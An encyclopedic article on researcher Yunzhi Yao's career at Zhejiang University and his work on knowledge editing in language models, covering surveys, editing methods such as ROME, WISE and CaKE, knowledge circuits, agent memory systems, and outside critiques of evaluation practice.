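# Yunzhi Yao: career and research on knowledge editing in language models

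## Who is Yunzhi Yao, and where has he studied and worked?

Yunzhi Yao is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing. He has done most of his research at Zhejiang University in China, where he joined the research group ZJUNLP as a doctoral student. He mainly studies knowledge editing, a family of methods for correcting what a large language model has learned. He was first author of a 2023 survey of these methods and of later studies of how a model retrieves and combines facts.

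A language model learns facts during training, which adjusts the numbers in its neural network, called parameters. After training, those facts stay the same, even if they are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation and time, as Zhang, Yao and Deng noted in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), a tutorial for researchers. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it. Some methods alter a small share of the parameters. Others leave the original parameters unchanged and add an auxiliary network that takes over in the selected cases.

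*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player. Suppose researchers edit a model to change his citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. Test edits are often deliberately false, so that a new answer can only have come from the edit. The model should now answer "United Kingdom" when asked about his citizenship, and its answers about other people should stay the same, a requirement known as locality. A harder test is to ask for the capital of Mathews's country of citizenship. This is a multi-hop question, which requires combining two facts, and edited models often still answer "Washington D.C." Much of Yao's later work concerns that failure.

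### The group at Zhejiang University

ZJUNLP works on language technology and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of entities joined by relations. Its research includes the automatic construction of these graphs, language model editing and reasoning, and applications in the life and material sciences. The group's background in knowledge graphs shows in how it writes about editing. A graph records a fact as a triple, such as (Eddie Mathews, citizenship, United States), and *CaKE* represents an edit as the same triple with its last element replaced.

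The two most important professors in Yao's career are Huajun Chen and Ningyu Zhang, and one or both appear on nearly all of his papers. Chen is a full professor in the College of Computer Science and Technology, directs a joint research centre with Alibaba and Ant Group, and was the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community for Chinese knowledge graphs. Zhang is an associate professor in the College of Software. According to the biographies in the 2023 tutorial, he is a doctoral supervisor, leads the group's work on knowledge graphs and language processing, and supervised the building of DeepKE, a toolkit for extracting facts from text. Yao was one of DeepKE's eighteen authors in 2022. The group's list of members does not pair students with supervisors, so it is unclear from the list which of the two formally supervised him.

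### Doctoral study, internships and a visit to UCLA

The fullest account of Yao's education is the short biography in the tutorial by Zhang and colleagues. In November 2023 he was a PhD candidate in Zhejiang's School of Computer Science and Technology. He had already been a research intern at Microsoft Research Asia, under Shaohan Huang, and at Alibaba Group. The biography does not give his first degree, the year he began the doctorate or the dates of either internship, and neither does the research group's website.

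His publications narrow the dates somewhat. His dblp listing begins in 2021. In April of that year he co-authored a preprint with Chen and Zhang, so he was working with the Zhejiang group by then. In June he was first author of a paper with Huang and three other co-authors, none of them from ZJUNLP, and in January 2022 he was first author of another with Huang, Chen and Zhang. The Microsoft internship therefore probably fell in or around 2021. The Alibaba internship is harder to date because the group and the company have worked together for years. In January 2022, for example, they jointly released OpenBG, a knowledge graph of business data.

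Later he spent time at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to a footnote in *CaKE*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2025, Yao did the work during a visit there. He kept his Zhejiang affiliation on the paper, and two of his co-authors, Jia-Chen Gu and Nanyun Peng, were at UCLA. An undated progress report by Yao, Chen and colleagues, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing Charting the Next Steps*, lists Yao himself under UCLA, again alongside Gu and Peng. (The Chen here is Canyu Chen of Northwestern University.)

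Neither document names his host or gives the dates of the stay. Peng is a reasonable guess, as the last author of *CaKE* and, according to Gu's home page, *Jia-Chen Gu (顾佳宸)*, one of the two hosts of Gu's postdoctoral position, with Kai-Wei Chang. Yao and Gu had worked together before *CaKE*, co-authoring a long study of knowledge editing in January 2024.

### From information extraction to editing

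*Adapt-and-Distill: Developing Small, Fast and Effective Pretrained Language Models for Domains*, the 2021 paper with the Microsoft co-authors, is about compact models for specialised fields. Over the next two years, Yao published mostly on information extraction, the task of pulling structured facts out of text, which groups like ZJUNLP use to fill their knowledge graphs. He co-authored *KnowPrompt*, on recognising the relation between two entities in a sentence, and a paper on using accompanying images to help with the same kind of task. He was first author of a paper at the 2023 SIGIR conference on building knowledge graphs from small amounts of training data.

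*Kformer* (2022), with Yao as first author, is more closely related to his later work on editing than his other papers from this period. It injects outside knowledge into the feed-forward layers of a Transformer, the standard design for language models. Several leading editing methods change these same layers, on the theory that they store facts. Yao was therefore working on where a model might hold knowledge before he published anything on editing.

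Yao was also first author of *Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), which addresses the problem that a model may hold relevant knowledge in its parameters but fail to use it. He and six co-authors added a prompt such as "As far as I know" to draw out what the model had stored on a subject, then injected that material back into the model. This method improved the results of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-3 on six commonsense reasoning tasks and on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, without searching outside documents.

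Editing is meant for stored knowledge that is wrong or out of date, which rumination can't help with. Yao's first paper on editing, the survey *Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities*, came out as a preprint, also in May 2023. Editing is the main topic of his papers in dblp from then on. By the end of that year he had also co-authored the editing toolkit EasyEdit, a study of the side effects of editing, and a paper on editing a model's personality. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) and *CaKE*, both with Yao as first author, then examined how the models work internally.

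### Memory for AI agents

Since late 2025, a second line of work, on memory systems for AI agents, has developed alongside editing. An AI agent is a language model that carries out long tasks, often over many sessions and with the help of other software. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once and retains nothing between sessions, so a memory system, which is a separate program, stores information and returns it to the model. Like editing, a memory system keeps a model's information current after training, but it stores that information outside the model without changing its parameters.

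Yao co-authored all of these papers but was first author on none. The earliest is *LightMem* (2025), a memory system designed for efficiency, on which Jizhan Fang was first author and Yao eighth of twelve. In *MobileMem* (2026), Xue, Deng, Ru and colleagues tested LightMem on 7,415 questions about the simulated phone use of 16 people. With GPT-5.4-mini, LightMem answered 33.8% correctly and came second to EverMemOS, which answered 39.4% correctly but used more text. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, LightMem came first at 27.1%, less than half a point ahead of the runner-up. The test was not independent, because although Yao had no part in it, Zhang was its corresponding author and several of LightMem's other authors contributed.

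Four more papers followed in 2026, and Yao's page in the ACL Anthology, a collection of computational linguistics conference papers, lists three of them. *StructMem* addresses a trade-off in how to store long conversations. A flat list of facts takes little computation but loses the links between events, while a full graph keeps the links but takes a lot of computation to build and breaks easily. *StructMem* stores each event with its time and periodically merges related events. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, this improved answers to multi-hop questions and questions about time, while using less computation than earlier systems.

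*EM²Mem* applies a similar idea to long videos. Existing systems tend to retrieve captions, frames and transcripts as separate fragments, which the model has to piece together. *EM²Mem* groups them by event when it builds the memory. Accuracy on three sets of video questions was 2.0 to 3.7 points higher than with the strongest competing memory system, and the amount of text the model had to process fell by about 64%.

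*TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the cost of long sessions. Companies that run language models commonly save the computation for the opening of a prompt, then reuse it and charge less when the next prompt opens with the same text. Many memory systems delete old text to keep prompts short, but if they delete text near the beginning, the saved computation can't be reused from that point on. *TokenPilot* keeps the opening stable and removes old material in batches, once the task no longer needs it. On two benchmarks, it cut costs by 56% to 87% while its task performance remained competitive with earlier systems.

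The fourth paper, *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), examines why memory systems go wrong. It converts a memory system's operations into a graph, so that a researcher can trace a piece of information from input to final answer and find the step at which it was lost or distorted. The researchers found that failures were systematic, and that typical causes were losing information during processing and retrieving the wrong records. Half of the paper's eighteen authors list an affiliation with Alibaba, which shows how close the group's ties to the company remain.

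Yao is the second author of a related 2026 paper about agents that act in simulated physical environments. Such agents often make plans that are logical but physically impossible. Baochang Ren, Yao and their co-authors built WorldMind, which collects rules from the agent's failed predictions and successful attempts and stores them outside the model. They argue that writing these rules into the model's parameters is too rigid, because the environment keeps changing and each change would require more training. Their objection is to training in particular, and Yao still seems interested in changing models internally, since the reference list of *MobileMem* includes a 2025 manuscript with him as first author, *Rethinking Knowledge Editing in Reasoning Era*.

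### Collaborators

As of 19 November 2026, the Anthology listed Yao as an author of 24 items, including two tutorials. Ningyu Zhang co-authored 19 of these, Huajun Chen 18 and Shumin Deng 16. Deng took a doctorate at Zhejiang and was a research fellow at the National University of Singapore at the time of the 2023 tutorial. The next most frequent co-authors were Mengru Wang, with six items, and Jizhan Fang and Ziwen Xu, with five each.

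These counts understate the collaboration, because the Anthology leaves out general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where *Knowledge Circuits* appeared. But they fairly reflect its structure, which is a small, stable core around Zhang, Chen and Deng and a changing set of colleagues who take turns as first author. Yao rarely publishes outside this group. Apart from the 2021 Microsoft paper, the clearest example in the Anthology is a 2026 study of how models learn and forget concepts, on which he was third author and worked with none of his regular co-authors.

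### Present position

It is unclear whether Yao has finished his doctorate. ZJUNLP lists him as a PhD student, but the newest milestone on its website dates from June 2023, so the list may be out of date. The tutorial biography that calls him a PhD candidate is also from 2023.

More recent sources show where he works but not his role. *MemTrace*, from May 2026, gives his affiliation as Zhejiang University, and *TokenPilot*, from June, gives him the same affiliation as Zhang. *Yunzhi Yao*, his profile on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed Zhejiang University, ZJUNLP and OpenKG as his organisations in June 2026. He was therefore very probably still at Zhejiang in mid-2026, either as a doctoral student or in a position after finishing his doctorate.

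## What did his surveys and tools show about knowledge editing?

By early 2023 several research groups had published methods for editing language models, but the field lacked a thorough comparison under uniform conditions. Yao's survey, *Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities*, aimed to provide one. It appeared in the proceedings of EMNLP 2023, a major conference on language processing, with Yao and Peng Wang as joint first authors among eight. The survey defined the task, compared nine existing methods with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and added a test on which most of the methods did badly. It did not propose a new editing method.

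### How the survey defined and tested an edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues treat a model as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an answer. An edit consists of a question and the new answer *y* that the model should give to it, where *y* differs from the model's current answer. Editing produces a second function, *f′*, which should behave as follows:

- *f′(x)* = *y* if *x* falls within the scope of the edit, meaning the original question and close equivalents of it
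- *f′(x)* = *f(x)* for every unrelated input

One of their examples concerns a man named Watts Humphrey. The edit changes the university he attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. Four tests then apply to the edited model:

- Reliability is accuracy on the edited question itself. Asked which university Humphrey attended, the model should answer "University of Michigan".
- Generalization, or generality, is accuracy on rephrasings, such as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?"
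- Locality is the share of unrelated questions, such as when a London clock tower was built, whose answers stay the same.
- Portability is accuracy on questions that depend on the new fact. Asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, the model should now answer Ann Arbor, where before the edit it would have answered Dublin.

The first three tests follow earlier work, and the survey added portability. Portability does not fit the formula above, because "Ann Arbor" is neither the edit's new answer nor the model's old one, so it needed its own questions. GPT-4 wrote many of these, and human evaluators checked the ones that require a further step of reasoning. Yao and his co-authors also tried to confirm that the model could already recall the second fact (here, the location of the University of Michigan), but they required only that the right answer be among its ten most likely predictions.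 Some portability failures may therefore reflect unreliable recall of the second fact more than a faulty edit.

### The two families of method

SERAC, T-Patcher and IKE all preserve the model's original parameters. SERAC stores edits outside the model and adds two small models. One, a classifier, estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If so, the other small model answers using the closest edit; otherwise the original model answers. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and trains it to respond only when that mistake comes up. IKE adds no parameters and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with 32 examples that show the model when to apply such a fact and when to ignore it.

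MEND, ROME and MEMIT change the original parameters. MEND takes the change that fine-tuning would make and passes it through a separately trained network, which converts it into a more targeted change. ROME uses causal analysis to find where in the network to edit. It treats the feed-forward matrix there as a store of keys and values. Each key represents a subject, such as Humphrey, and its value holds the model's information about that subject. ROME then solves a constrained least-squares problem so that Humphrey's key returns the new value and the other stored pairs change as little as possible. It can insert only one fact at a time. MEMIT extends the calculation to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

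### Results in 2023

The main experiments tested T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on ZsRE, which contains factual questions with rephrasings, and CounterFact, which contains false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. The scores below, from Yao, Wang and colleagues, are percentages for GPT-J on ZsRE. They are now mainly of historical interest because these models are small and old by current standards.

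| Method | Changes original parameters | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability (one further step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | No | 90.2 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 5.5 |
| T-Patcher | No | 97.1 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 3.1 |
| IKE | No | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| MEND | Yes | 98.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 11.3 |
| ROME | Yes | 99.2 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | Yes | 99.2 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 52.7 |

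Editing looked nearly solved on the older tests, but the methods did much worse on portability questions like the one about Humphrey's city. Every method scored more than 40 points lower on these questions than on reliability, and three of the six scored below 12%. The authors attributed SERAC's low score to the limits of its classifier and its small second model.

Another portability test used a different name for the same subject, such as "PR domain containing 16" for PRDM16. ROME scored 37% and MEMIT 28%, which suggests that their edits were tied to a particular wording of the name. A further test reversed the relation. For example, after an edit that makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth as Babur's son. MEND scored zero on these questions, ROME 46% and IKE 93%.

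IKE, the only method in the table that worked entirely through the prompt, had the best overall portability. Its locality was weaker because the added text also influenced answers to unrelated questions. The methods that changed the model's parameters had a similar problem in a harder locality test. When the researchers placed the edited statement before an unrelated question, the edited model often repeated the edited answer, and ROME's locality on GPT-J fell to 50%.

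In most of these experiments, the authors made one edit, tested it and then undid it. A model in real use would need to keep many edits, so they also tested edits made in batches and in sequence. In batches, MEMIT maintained its reliability and generalization with up to 1,000 simultaneous edits, though its locality declined. SERAC handled 100 edits without loss, and the authors' hardware did not allow them to test it with more. MEND deteriorated quickly. In sequence, SERAC and T-Patcher remained generally stable. MEND declined significantly by 10 edits and ROME by 100, while MEMIT declined more gradually beyond 100. The authors attributed these declines to the changes in parameters, each of which moves the model further from its original state.

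Success also depended on the model. ROME's reliability on ZsRE was 99% on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22% on OPT-13B, where a matrix the method needs to invert was not invertible.

### EasyEdit and the *Comprehensive Study*

One obstacle to such comparisons was that each method had its own code and input format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*, presented a free toolkit that puts them behind a common interface. Yao was fifth of its 14 authors. A user chooses a method and a model, then supplies a prompt, the new answer and any rephrasings for testing. EasyEdit returns the edited model with its scores. The published version covered ten methods, including all those in the table except T-Patcher, and models such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen. It also supported batch and sequential editing. (A later version, EasyEdit2, is mainly for steering behaviour.)

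The toolkit's own results on LLaMA-2 seemed to show better portability, with SERAC at 58% and ROME at 57%, but these scores may not have measured only the transfer of new facts. GRACE, a method that stores edits in a lookup table, scored 57% on portability in the same experiment but only 0.4% on rephrasings of the edited question. An edit that fails on a rephrasing is unlikely to support further reasoning, so the portability measure probably also counted something else, such as partly matching answers.

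In January 2024, Zhang, Yao and colleagues published a much longer survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Yao was second of 22 authors and one of five who contributed equally. This survey sorted methods into three groups, by analogy with stages of human learning. Methods in the first group show the model outside information, those in the second merge a learned representation of the new fact into its internal activity, and those in the third change its parameters.

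The study also introduced KnowEdit, a benchmark that covers inserting new facts, modifying old ones and erasing unwanted ones. The 2023 survey had left out erasure. From experiments on 12 datasets, Yao and his co-authors concluded that current methods could update facts with little disruption to a model's general abilities, but they warned that editing could have unintended consequences.

### Side effects and repeated edits

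Some of the same researchers had already examined such consequences in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), later published at ICLR 2024. Zhoubo Li was first author and Yao third of six. Knowledge conflict, one of two side effects the paper describes, arises when edits contradict each other and makes the model's answers inconsistent. The researchers suggested using logical rules or a knowledge graph to detect such conflicts.

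The other side effect, knowledge distortion, can result from editing the same fact repeatedly. According to *OneEdit* (2024), which describes an editing system built around a knowledge graph, methods such as ROME and MEMIT leave traces of earlier edits, so the parameters hold several conflicting versions of the fact and the model expresses it less well. Li, Yao and their co-authors proposed a remedy called Multi-Label Edit, but wrote that the problem needed more work.

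*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), on which Yao was fifth of nine authors, addressed the related problem of making many different edits over time. The team argued that existing methods could not combine reliability, generalization and locality over a long sequence of edits. Methods that changed the original parameters damaged other knowledge, while lookup methods such as GRACE worked for the exact question but failed on rephrasings.

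WISE copies part of one feed-forward layer and makes all edits in the copy, which the authors call a side memory. The original stays as it was. For each question *x*, WISE then measures how differently the two versions respond:

Δ(*x*) = ‖*a(x)* · (*W′* − *W*)‖

Here *W* is the original matrix, *W′* is the edited copy, and *a(x)* is the activity that the question produces in that layer. Training pushes Δ up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. WISE uses the smallest Δ among the edited questions as a threshold. If a question's Δ is above the threshold, WISE uses the side memory; otherwise it uses the original matrix.

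As edits accumulate in the side memory, they could still interfere with each other. WISE therefore divides them into groups and gives each group its own copy of the side memory, where that group's edits can change only a random subset of the parameters. If each subset covers a fifth of the parameters, any two subsets share only about 4% of the total. WISE then merges the copies into one.

WISE was a substantial advance by the tests then in use. After 1,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-2-7B, it scored 77% on reliability, 72% on generalization and 100% on locality. GRACE had higher reliability, at 93%, but only 8% generalization. ROME's reliability had fallen to about 1%.

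### The tutorials and the case for editing

Yao also taught this material at two conferences. At the 2023 tutorial by Zhang and colleagues, he taught both sessions on methods that change parameters, as well as the session on software tools. He taught more in May 2024, covering both families of method and the tools session in 110 of the 210 minutes of teaching, according to the schedule in Zhang, Yao and Deng (2024), *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*.

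According to the tutorials, editing can correct facts with less computation than retraining, and could also reduce harmful output. In the *Comprehensive Study*, Zhang and colleagues also argue against relying on retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They point out that the search may return irrelevant material and gives little control over exactly which information changes.

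The claim about computing time is reasonable for a few corrections, but some editing methods need long preparation. In the 2023 survey, Yao, Wang and colleagues found that MEND could make ten edits to GPT-J in about half a second, but only after its extra network had been trained for over seven hours. SERAC needed more than 36 hours on three graphics processors, and ROME and MEMIT needed preparatory calculations that could take hours or days. This preparation is done once for each model, so it matters less as the number of edits grows, provided the model can tolerate that many.

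In the 2024 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues also warn that misapplied editing could make a model produce harmful or inappropriate content, and they call for ethical guidelines and "robust safeguards". The 2023 survey gave nearly the same warning about ill-intentioned editing. Neither explains what the safeguards should be, a notable gap given that the group also distributes the tools.

### Does editing damage the rest of the model?

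Outside researchers soon questioned whether edited models remained usable. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of side effects, identified knowledge distortion and a loss of general ability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied that loss in detail in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* They made sequences of edits to several models, including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested them on general knowledge, arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

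Most methods did little harm to the models below about 20 edits. Beyond that, ROME did severe harm, while a few methods, such as the MEMIT variant PMET, could make hundreds of edits without severe harm. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every input with an empty string or random characters. Larger models were generally harmed less, and instruction-tuned models declined more slowly.

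These findings don't necessarily contradict the *Comprehensive Study*, since both support the view that a small number of edits is fairly safe. But they undermine the idea of using the methods of that time to keep a model up to date for years. Editing also saves less computing time as the number of edits grows. Li and colleagues estimate that 10,000 edits to Llama2-7B with MEMIT would take about 120 hours on one graphics processor. Methods that add modules leave the original parameters unchanged, but the standard software for running language models often can't accommodate them.

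The same study reported that even a few dozen edits could weaken a model's safety, but the evidence for this is less direct. The two tests measured whether models chose truthful answers and whether they could recognise toxic text, not how they respond to someone actively seeking harmful help. Still, the result raises the possibility that well-intentioned edits could cause some of the harm that the tutorial associates with misuse.

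### Were the tests realistic?

Yang, Sun and colleagues made the most damaging criticism of the published scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (ACL 2025). They collected 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets and tried to correct a model's wrong answers by editing it. Six methods, all run through EasyEdit, corrected an average of only 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's errors, whereas earlier tests had put reliability at about 96%.

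The difference came mainly from how researchers had scored the answers. A language model produces an answer in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. The older tests supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues cite both Yao's 2023 survey and *WISE* as examples of this older procedure.

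The cut-off hid many errors. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then made a false statement about when it ends. In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own, and WISE's fell from 70% to 5%. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

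WISE did particularly badly under realistic scoring. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, it scored 20% under realistic conditions and 80% by the older procedure, close to the 77% originally reported on a different dataset. The original result therefore seems to have been accurate, but it measured a much easier task than answering a question unaided. Part of the failure is that the edited model doesn't stop after the correct answer and goes on to give a false one. This may be easier to fix than a failure to learn the fact, but it still gives the user a poor answer.

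Across the three models tested, every method except a form of fine-tuning became nearly unusable after 1,000 sequential edits, with average reliability of 9.3%. The fine-tuning method reached 40.5% but badly damaged unrelated knowledge. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), He, Song and colleagues also found that methods that change parameters perform poorly under realistic conditions. They considered reasoning from information in the prompt more robust, which is consistent with IKE's strong portability in Yao's survey two years earlier. Yang and colleagues did not test prompt-based methods and still regard efficient parameter editing as worth pursuing.

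### Longer sequences in 2026

Newer methods largely answer the objection that models collapse after many edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why some recent editors keep working over long sequences of edits in *More Edits, More Stable*, an ICML paper that Yao did not work on. They found that these editors share a step called lifelong normalization, which rescales each new training signal using the running average and spread of the signals from all edits so far. In theory, this limits the size of each change and makes unrelated changes less likely to interfere with each other. In experiments, early edits helped later ones succeed, and removing the normalization step caused performance to collapse.

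Their own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and a more thorough form of rescaling. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, it scored 91% on the edited facts, while MEMIT scored 0.1%. On another dataset it still scored 72% after 500,000 edits, and the researchers tested sequences of up to two million. The edited model's performance on five general language tasks stayed close to the unedited model's through 30,000 edits. Each edit took about a tenth of a second.

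These results show that the best current methods are no longer limited to a few dozen edits. They do less to address the criticism that the tests are unrealistic. Ma and colleagues chose measures in line with earlier editing papers, so their scores may be inflated in the way *Mirage* describes. Testing freely generated answers would make the comparison more convincing. Portability also remains a problem. After StableEdit made roughly 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, the model scored 79% on the edited facts but only 37% on multi-hop questions, the kind of failure that Yao's *CaKE* tries to correct.

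## How do models store and use facts, according to his research?

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that a model recalls a fact through many components working together. They called the necessary set of components and connections a knowledge circuit. They considered it too simple to assume, as many early editing methods did, that a model stores a fact in a small region of its network, usually in the feed-forward layers. Yao was the first of the paper's seven authors.

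### Finding a knowledge circuit

A Transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with two types of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), transform the information at each position separately. Each component takes the combined output of those in earlier layers as input and adds its own output. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

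To find the circuit for a fact such as (France, official language, French), Yao and colleagues removed one edge at a time, replacing the information it carried with zeros. They then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

*S(e)* = log *G(o | s, r)* − log *G∖e(o | s, r)*

Here *s* is the subject (France), *r* is the relation (official language) and *o* is the correct answer (French). *G* is the graph before the removal, and *G∖e* is the graph without edge *e*. If *S(e)* was below a small threshold, the researchers discarded the edge and went on to the next. The remaining edges formed the circuit. For GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, finding the circuit took one to two days of computing for each type of knowledge.

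A circuit that contains what the model needs should work without the rest of the network. To test this, the team built circuits for 14 types of knowledge, using facts that the model mostly knew, and ran each circuit alone. They scored each one by Hit@10, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With less than 10% of the graph, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the facts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On other facts of the same types, the circuits averaged 0.47 and the full model 0.44. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00.

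Scores varied widely around these averages. On the new facts, the circuits did better than the full model for five types of knowledge, worse for four and equally well for five. The circuit for countries' languages scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 for the full model. The authors suggest this may be because the model's other components add noise. But for the colour of a fruit's inside, the circuit scored only 0.20, compared with 1.00 for the full model, even on the facts used to build the circuit. The dataset had only 24 examples of countries' languages and 36 of fruit colours, so a few answers could change a score a lot. The results are good evidence that a small part of the network can reproduce much of the model's recall, but the method clearly misses some of what the model uses.

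### Recall, errors and edits inside a circuit

When GPT-2 Medium completes "The official language of France is", an attention head in layer 14, called a relation head, focuses on the word "language" and produces related words. A mover head in the same layer carries information about France to the end of the prompt. The MLP in layer 17 combines this information, making "French" the top-ranked answer, and later layers make it more probable. Removing a mover head made other languages, such as Italian and Spanish, more likely, while removing a relation head made words with little meaning, such as "a" and "that", more likely.

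Some false answers seem to arise when a mover head selects the wrong information. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" became more prominent in the early layers. A mover head at about layer 15 then selected "Malaysian", and the later layers did not correct the mistake. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) later used knowledge circuits to study a related error, in which a common fact masks a rarer one.

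Yao and his co-authors also examined the inner workings of edited models, using an edit that made Intel the creator of a device called the Platform Controller Hub. ROME added the new information where the model processes the device's name. A mover head that had carried the word "controller" before the edit then carried "Intel". Fine-tuning wrote "Intel" directly into the edited layer, where it dominated everything that followed. After either edit, the model also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues concluded that an edit may leave the stored fact in place and only add a signal to the circuit.

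A strong signal of this kind can also disrupt multi-hop questions. After changing the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China in a model, the researchers asked for that country's currency. The model answered "China" because the mover head now extracted the edited answer instead of the currency. This is a single case in a small model, but it suggested that editing methods should account for how a model uses a fact as well as where it stores it.

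### How a model answers a two-hop question

*CaKE*, published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, examines this problem in larger models. Its main example is the question about the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, which the edited model still answers with "Washington" when it should answer "London". According to Yao and colleagues, a model answers such a question in three stages:

1. The early layers identify the country, known as the bridge entity because it links the two facts. The model holds this information at the end of the phrase "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of".
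2. The middle layers carry the country, along with the relation "capital", to the last position in the question.
3. The later layers combine the two and produce the name of the capital.

To test this account, the team replaced pieces of the model's internal activity at the last position, a technique called patching. One prompt asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If the model uses the bridge entity at that position, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements worked in 85% of cases for LLaMA3-8B and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 56% and 55%. The evidence is strong for the bridge entity and much weaker for the relation, which the team lists among the matters that need closer study.

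Unedited models also fail at questions like these, even when they store both facts. Yao and his co-authors identified two causes. In some cases the bridge entity reaches the last position, but its signal is apparently too weak to trigger the next step. In LLaMA3-8B, they detected the bridge entity there in 60% of these cases but the correct final answer in only 23%. The model could use the same bridge entity in other questions.

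In other cases the bridge entity usually doesn't reach the last position. The researchers detected it there in only 18% of these cases, compared with 68% when the model answered correctly. When it did appear, it was typically around layer 21 of 32, probably too late for the remaining layers to use. When the entity had not reached the last position, copying it there directly usually helped more than strengthening information already at a given position, which worked better for weak signals.

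A model may also take a shortcut, such as linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris without identifying the country. The team therefore selected questions that LLaMA3-8B could answer without the first relation and edited the fact that the shortcut would skip. In about 65% of cases, the model's answer changed to match the edit, which suggests that the model often, but not always, used that fact instead of the shortcut.

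### Why ordinary edits fail, and how CaKE trains a model

The three stages suggest why editing only certain layers is unreliable. ROME edits an early layer, but if the edited fact is needed for the second step, the model may not identify the relevant entity until after that layer. WISE edits a late layer, and by then the model may already have used the old version of a fact needed for the first step.

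The results partly support this explanation. On LLaMA3-8B, ROME's accuracy was 17% when the edited fact came first and 8% when it came second, while WISE scored 50% and 67%. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but ROME failed more than 80% of the time even in the order that should suit it, so the position of the edited layer can't be the whole explanation.

CaKE, which stands for circuit-aware knowledge editing, gives the model practice in using the new fact. If the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, the training data include three types of text:

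- Plain statements of the fact, with paraphrases.
- Tasks in which the model must identify the person before recalling the fact. For example, a prompt says that the person wears green clothes, then asks for the citizenship of the person in green. This is meant to make the fact available in later layers.
- Tasks in which the model must recall the fact before taking another step. A prompt might say that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then ask which page mentions the person's country.

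The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so this practice does not reveal answers to the test questions. Another language model, GLM-4-plus, generated examples from templates, and the team reports spending about $20 on synthetic data for the whole dataset. They then trained the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. They say they applied it to all layers because it was still difficult to determine which was best.

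### How well CaKE worked

The main test was MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that each require two to four facts, at least one of them edited. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Yao and his co-authors reported. "Single steps" are the separate questions that make up each multi-hop question.

| Method | Single steps, LLaMA3-8B | Multi-hop, LLaMA3-8B | Multi-hop, LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
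| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | Not tested |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | Not tested |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | Not tested |

ROME and MEMIT did well on single steps but badly when the model had to combine them, while CaKE did much better on both. In the Mathews example, the model answered "London" after editing with CaKE but "Moscow" after editing with MEMIT. CaKE also did little harm to general ability. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one point, and its score on school mathematics problems rose slightly.

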